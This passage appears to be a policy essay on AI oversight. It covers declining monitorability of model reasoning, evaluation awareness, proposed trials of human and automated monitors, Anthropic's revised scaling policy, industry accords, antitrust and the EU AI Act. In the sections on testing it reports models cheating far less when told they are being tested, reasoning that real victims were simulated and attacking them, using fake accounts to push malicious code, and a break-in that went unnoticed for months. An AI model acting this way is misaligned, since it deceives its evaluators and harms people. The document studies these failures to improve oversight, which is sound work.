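Developers have mostly promised to measure the problem. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns against a race into "unmonitorability". He co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate how well monitors can follow their models and to publish the results. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers report these results to the EU's AI Office. Pachocki also told reporters that OpenAI was discussing possible standards with outside organisations.

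OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, so it has its own reasons to keep its models' reasoning readable. But a duty to report a decline in monitorability does not require a company to withhold the model. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor and Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline in Gemini 4 Argon, but both companies released the models.

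A stronger promise would set a minimum, such as the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor must catch by reading the model's reasoning, and specify what the company will do if a model falls below it. The carmakers' experience under the Clean Air Act suggests that such a requirement affects design only if companies have to prepare for its enforcement.

### AISI's report of December 2026

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added in the technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

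凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when researchers instructed them to, although they could not keep this up over very long texts. AISI gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

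In a simulated test, a monitor that read only actions also failed more often with recent models than with earlier ones. This result is relevant to auto mode, whose monitor does not read reasoning either, but AISI tested a model with its usual safeguards switched off. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

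In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of runs.

That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real tasks. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and one that suspected a test in every task, including real ones, would score just as high. To interpret the figure, we would also need to know how often the same model suspects a test when it is working for a customer, and that number is missing.

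### What a passed test is worth

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes tests less useful only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how common this suspicion is but gives little to no estimate of how much it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audits, researchers look inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and that this has shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The rise is moderate, and the measure does not show whether the choices became better or worse.

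peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly, though in an experiment that took only a couple of days. The researcher gave models a task on which they were tempted to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, at 57 and 53 per cent. This was one artificial task, but a test that the model recognised would have understated its cheating by a factor of five.

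Suppose that one model in ten would misbehave seriously in use, that a test exposes 80 per cent of such models, and that safe models always pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10 per cent to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If unsafe models recognise the test and hold back as much as Fable 5.2 did, the test exposes only about 16 per cent of them. The chance that a model is unsafe after it passes is then about 8.5 per cent, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test.

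Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could use such reasoning to excuse any failure, and this model's belief that nobody real was involved was wrong in the real incident.

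Newer models have behaved better in reruns of such incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. Either explanation could be right, and we will not find out which by running more tests that the models recognise.

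After Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had privately considered in about 29 per cent of transcripts that it might be in a test, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argued for relying less on testing before release and more on gradual release and live monitoring. That is sensible, but live monitoring partly depends on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. It also finds faults only once the model is in use.

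### A trial of people, monitors and both

Anthropic's experiment compared a monitor with inattentive strangers. A fairer trial would use rested experts with something to lose, and assign similar tasks at random to four kinds of review:

1. An expert approves every action.
2. A monitor approves every action.
3. A monitor approves most actions and refers doubtful ones to an expert.
4. A monitor approves every action, and an expert also reads a random sample of what it allowed.

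The design includes the fourth arm because an expert who sees only the monitor's alarms cannot learn what the monitor misses. Only half of the monitors should have access to the agent's written reasoning. Comparing the two halves would show how much protection would be lost if that reasoning became unavailable.

An outside body would plant the imitation dangerous actions and keep the list secret from the developer. For each arm, it would record misses, false alarms, minutes to detection and tasks completed, and weight each miss by the damage the real action would have done. In unclear cases, before the person who set the task learned the reviewer's decision, it would ask them whether they had authorised the action.

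The trial would need about 800 planted actions in each arm to distinguish a miss rate of 11 per cent from one of 7 per cent with the usual standards of statistical confidence. If one action in 100 is planted, the experts in the first arm have to read 80,000 actions. At 50 a day each, that is 1,600 working days, or about six weeks for 50 people. Making planted actions rarer would be more realistic but would multiply the work, while more common ones would keep the experts unnaturally alert.

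The experiment would cost a few million dollars, which is little for a company that sells agents to millions of programmers. If rested experts caught few of the actions that the monitor allowed, companies could stop asking people to approve commands and have them work on plans, unclear cases and investigations instead. If the experts caught most of them, companies should keep per-action approval wherever a mistake could do serious harm, and the original testers' poor results would have been due to how companies organise review.

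## Whether one developer can keep a practice that its rivals drop

A company may drop an effective oversight practice because its rivals do not follow it. Any developer can halt a training run for two months, but its competitors will keep training. The practice is feasible for the industry as a whole, but perhaps not for a company that is the only one following it. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026, when it withdrew its best-known safety promise.

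### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model would need at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under a later version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

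Anthropic loosened smaller parts of the policy first. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent assessments had left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Each change had a plausible reason, as steps usually do in Rasmussen's model of drift.

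Anthropic withdrew the promise openly and deliberately, citing a collective action problem in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In such a problem, everyone would gain if all acted together, but nobody gains by acting alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

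It therefore split its old commitments into a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

Anthropic's own commitments nearly match what it recommends for all developers when the risk is help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It still promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, which engineers have since made cheap to run. The gap is much wider for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a state-backed thief or a malicious employee could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. It has given up its own earlier promise in this area, which might have required it to stop. It now plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the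 logs for problems, but it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the result.

Anthropic added two kinds of publication. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that argument depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, the board and a separate trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions.

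### When Anthropic would still wait

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept this appendix.

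Neither situation covers a close race with one careless rival, which is what Anthropic says it fears. The second is also hard to reach. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even then, Anthropic would need strong evidence that they had.

### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked Anthropic in April 2026 for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the old policy later. He still thought the company had broken promises that people relied on. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some of its employees had defended it to outsiders as a firm commitment to pause. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the exception for rivals had become much broader. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards only if another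 developer was already crossing the threshold without safeguards, while the new one let Anthropic cross first. He expected this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He acknowledged that people had easily got the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He thinks firm commitments were a mistake because companies had to choose them before they knew enough. This is a good argument against fixing a detailed list of controls years in advance, but a weaker one against the promise to pause. A company can promise to stop when it lacks adequate safeguards without yet knowing what they will be.

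The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company more reason to loosen its own. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the same nonprofit organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that it warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers cited the February change and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including some who want AI built as fast as possible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

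The signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is unfair to the February revision, which the company announced and explained. The charge about lobbying matters more here, because a company that says it cannot keep a practice its rivals drop should want a law that makes everyone keep it.

### Anthropic's reply, and a delay of six weeks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's fullest answer on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company can get its rivals to improve their safety practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works better for a company in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field. He still considers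 a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

There is some evidence that one developer's safety practices can raise its rivals' standards. After Anthropic published its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and GovAI notes that such frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. But while rivals adopted the practice of writing a framework and testing models against it, they did not adopt the unconditional promise to pause, which Anthropic later withdrew.

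Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company could extend the delay in January and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

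Anthropic paused at a time of its own choosing, after withdrawing its promise to pause. Mowshowitz said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Whether the six-week pause qualifies is debatable, since Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. At least that morning, investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. But the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

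Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, which is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if every developer had to wait.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

The other two leading developers also have clauses about rivals. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood that year.

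| Developer | What lets it relax safeguards or proceed without them | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A rival is passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act |
| Anthropic, since then | Its own judgment that benefits justify the risk, outside the two situations in the appendix | Explain the decision in a Risk Report |
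| OpenAI | Confirmation that a rival has developed or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Say so publicly, do not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | The clause sets none |

OpenAI's terms are the strictest of the current three. If every developer had them, none could relax its safeguards first, so the safeguards would hold until someone outside the arrangement relaxed theirs. Developers would then still have to stay more protective than that rival, but this would not help much if the rival had almost no protection. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest, because the company says only that its adoption of its protocols may depend on what others do.

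The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Competition may explain the reversals, but so may the money that armed forces could offer.

Developers also disagree about what good practice is, and a rival is unlikely to match a safeguard that it does not recognise as one. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral, a French developer that came last in the index, objected that the ranking penalises companies whose customers can run the model themselves and add their own controls.

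### How soon a rival must notice

These clauses all depend on reciprocity, as the bombing rules did in 1939, so each company needs a way to find out when another stops following the norm.

A simple model shows why. Suppose two developers each earn c a month while both keep a practice. If one secretly drops it, that company earns d, which is more than c, for k months. Then the other finds out and drops it too, and both earn p a month from then on. Let δ be the value of next month's earnings relative to this month's. Keeping the practice pays if

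δᵏ ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

Suppose c = 10, d = 14 and p = 8, so the right-hand side is two-thirds. If δ is 0.95, cheating is not worthwhile as long as the rival notices within seven months. If the companies think the race may soon be over and δ is only 0.8, the rival has to notice within one month, so a faster race requires each company to be able to detect a lapse sooner.

If both companies would earn more without the practice, p is larger than c and the right-hand side is above one. Reciprocity then can't work at any level of visibility, so somebody has to enforce the rule. Companies may well all earn more without safeguards that mainly protect people who are not customers.

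Anyone with an account can test whether a released model refuses a dangerous request, but outsiders cannot see whether a company waited 14 days before using a new model in its own research. Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in by one of its own models, so a rival might need much longer to notice that another company had let a practice lapse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls outside evaluators who work inside a company "the key step for *verifiability*". They would have much the same access as employees and would check that the company keeps its commitments, somewhat as bank supervisors do. Anthropic adopted this step unilaterally and has begun working with such evaluators. For rivals to reciprocate, the evaluators must also be free to tell others what they find. When METR tested GPT-5.6, it needed OpenAI's approval for what it published, and a rival could not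 safely rely on reports made on those terms.

### The White House accord

Six companies now have a set of commitments in common. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord had no dates at first. Stan lists those that the companies agreed in December:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
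|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord makes it less likely that one company will pay for an auditor while its rivals do not. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits, and each will have its own internal standards, so an auditor could approve two companies for quite different behaviour. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves the companies to police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as continued self-regulation.

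Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, sees a loophole in the plan for independent audits (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). She has an interest in stricter requirements, but the question of who checks the auditors is fair. The American stock market rule, by contrast, bound every broker by law.

The accord also does not bind anyone who did not sign it, including every Chinese developer. It could reduce the pressure that the six put on one another, but it would not address the foreign competition that Amodei gives as a reason not to stop.

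### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to agree on a slower pace may break competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

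American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, and courts do not normally infer one just because rivals say or do similar things. If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court did not accept that competition itself could be dangerous. An agreement among AI companies to train more slowly could be struck down for the same reason.

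Companies can still lobby jointly for a law that binds them all and help write technical standards. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in November that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

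Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a private agreement on pace, but it is a poor reason to drop testing or monitoring, because a company can keep those without its rivals' consent.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

A law avoids the antitrust problem and binds companies that would not volunteer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and many kinds of policing.

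The article mostly specifies what oversight must achieve and leaves the steps open. It does not generally require a person to approve every action, but two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An ordinary programming agent is not usually a high-risk system.

The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

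When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards were late and that some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law. Without those standards, companies would have found it harder and more expensive to show that they complied. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on European business, and the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that summer. The Commission did not argue that people were unable to oversee the systems.

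The delay is therefore not evidence that human oversight is infeasible. It shows that a common rule can be postponed for everyone at once, even when no company has to fear that its rivals will ignore it.

### What would show that a common rule helps

What a company pays for a practice has two parts. One is what it would pay whatever its rivals did, such as staff, computing and delayed sales. The other is the business it loses to rivals that do without the practice. If A is the first part, R the second, and s the share of R that would go to companies the rule binds, then under a common rule the practice costs

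A + (1 − s)R

Suppose a two-month wait costs a developer $1 billion in delayed sales and another $3 billion in customers who leave. If a rule also binds the rivals who would have gained 90 per cent of that $3 billion, the developer's total loss falls from $4 billion to $1.3 billion. The rule hardly helps if most of the customers would go to companies it doesn't cover.

Nobody has published real figures on whether one developer can keep a practice that its rivals drop, but a regulator could collect them. It should choose a practice that companies say they cannot keep up alone, such as 20 business days of outside testing or a 60-day wait before using a new model for research. Before a rule requiring the practice took effect, each company would report how often it followed the practice and what business it lost as a result. Afterwards, the regulator would check compliance, launch dates, and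 whether customers moved to developers that the rule did not bind.

If every company kept the practice under a shared rule and none fell behind the others, competition probably caused the earlier difficulty. The evidence would be stronger if the rule later lapsed and the companies dropped the practice again within months. If they continued without the rule, they could have kept the practice all along. If they still fought the rule when it bound every serious rival, the main obstacle was the burden of the practice itself, even if they had blamed competitors.
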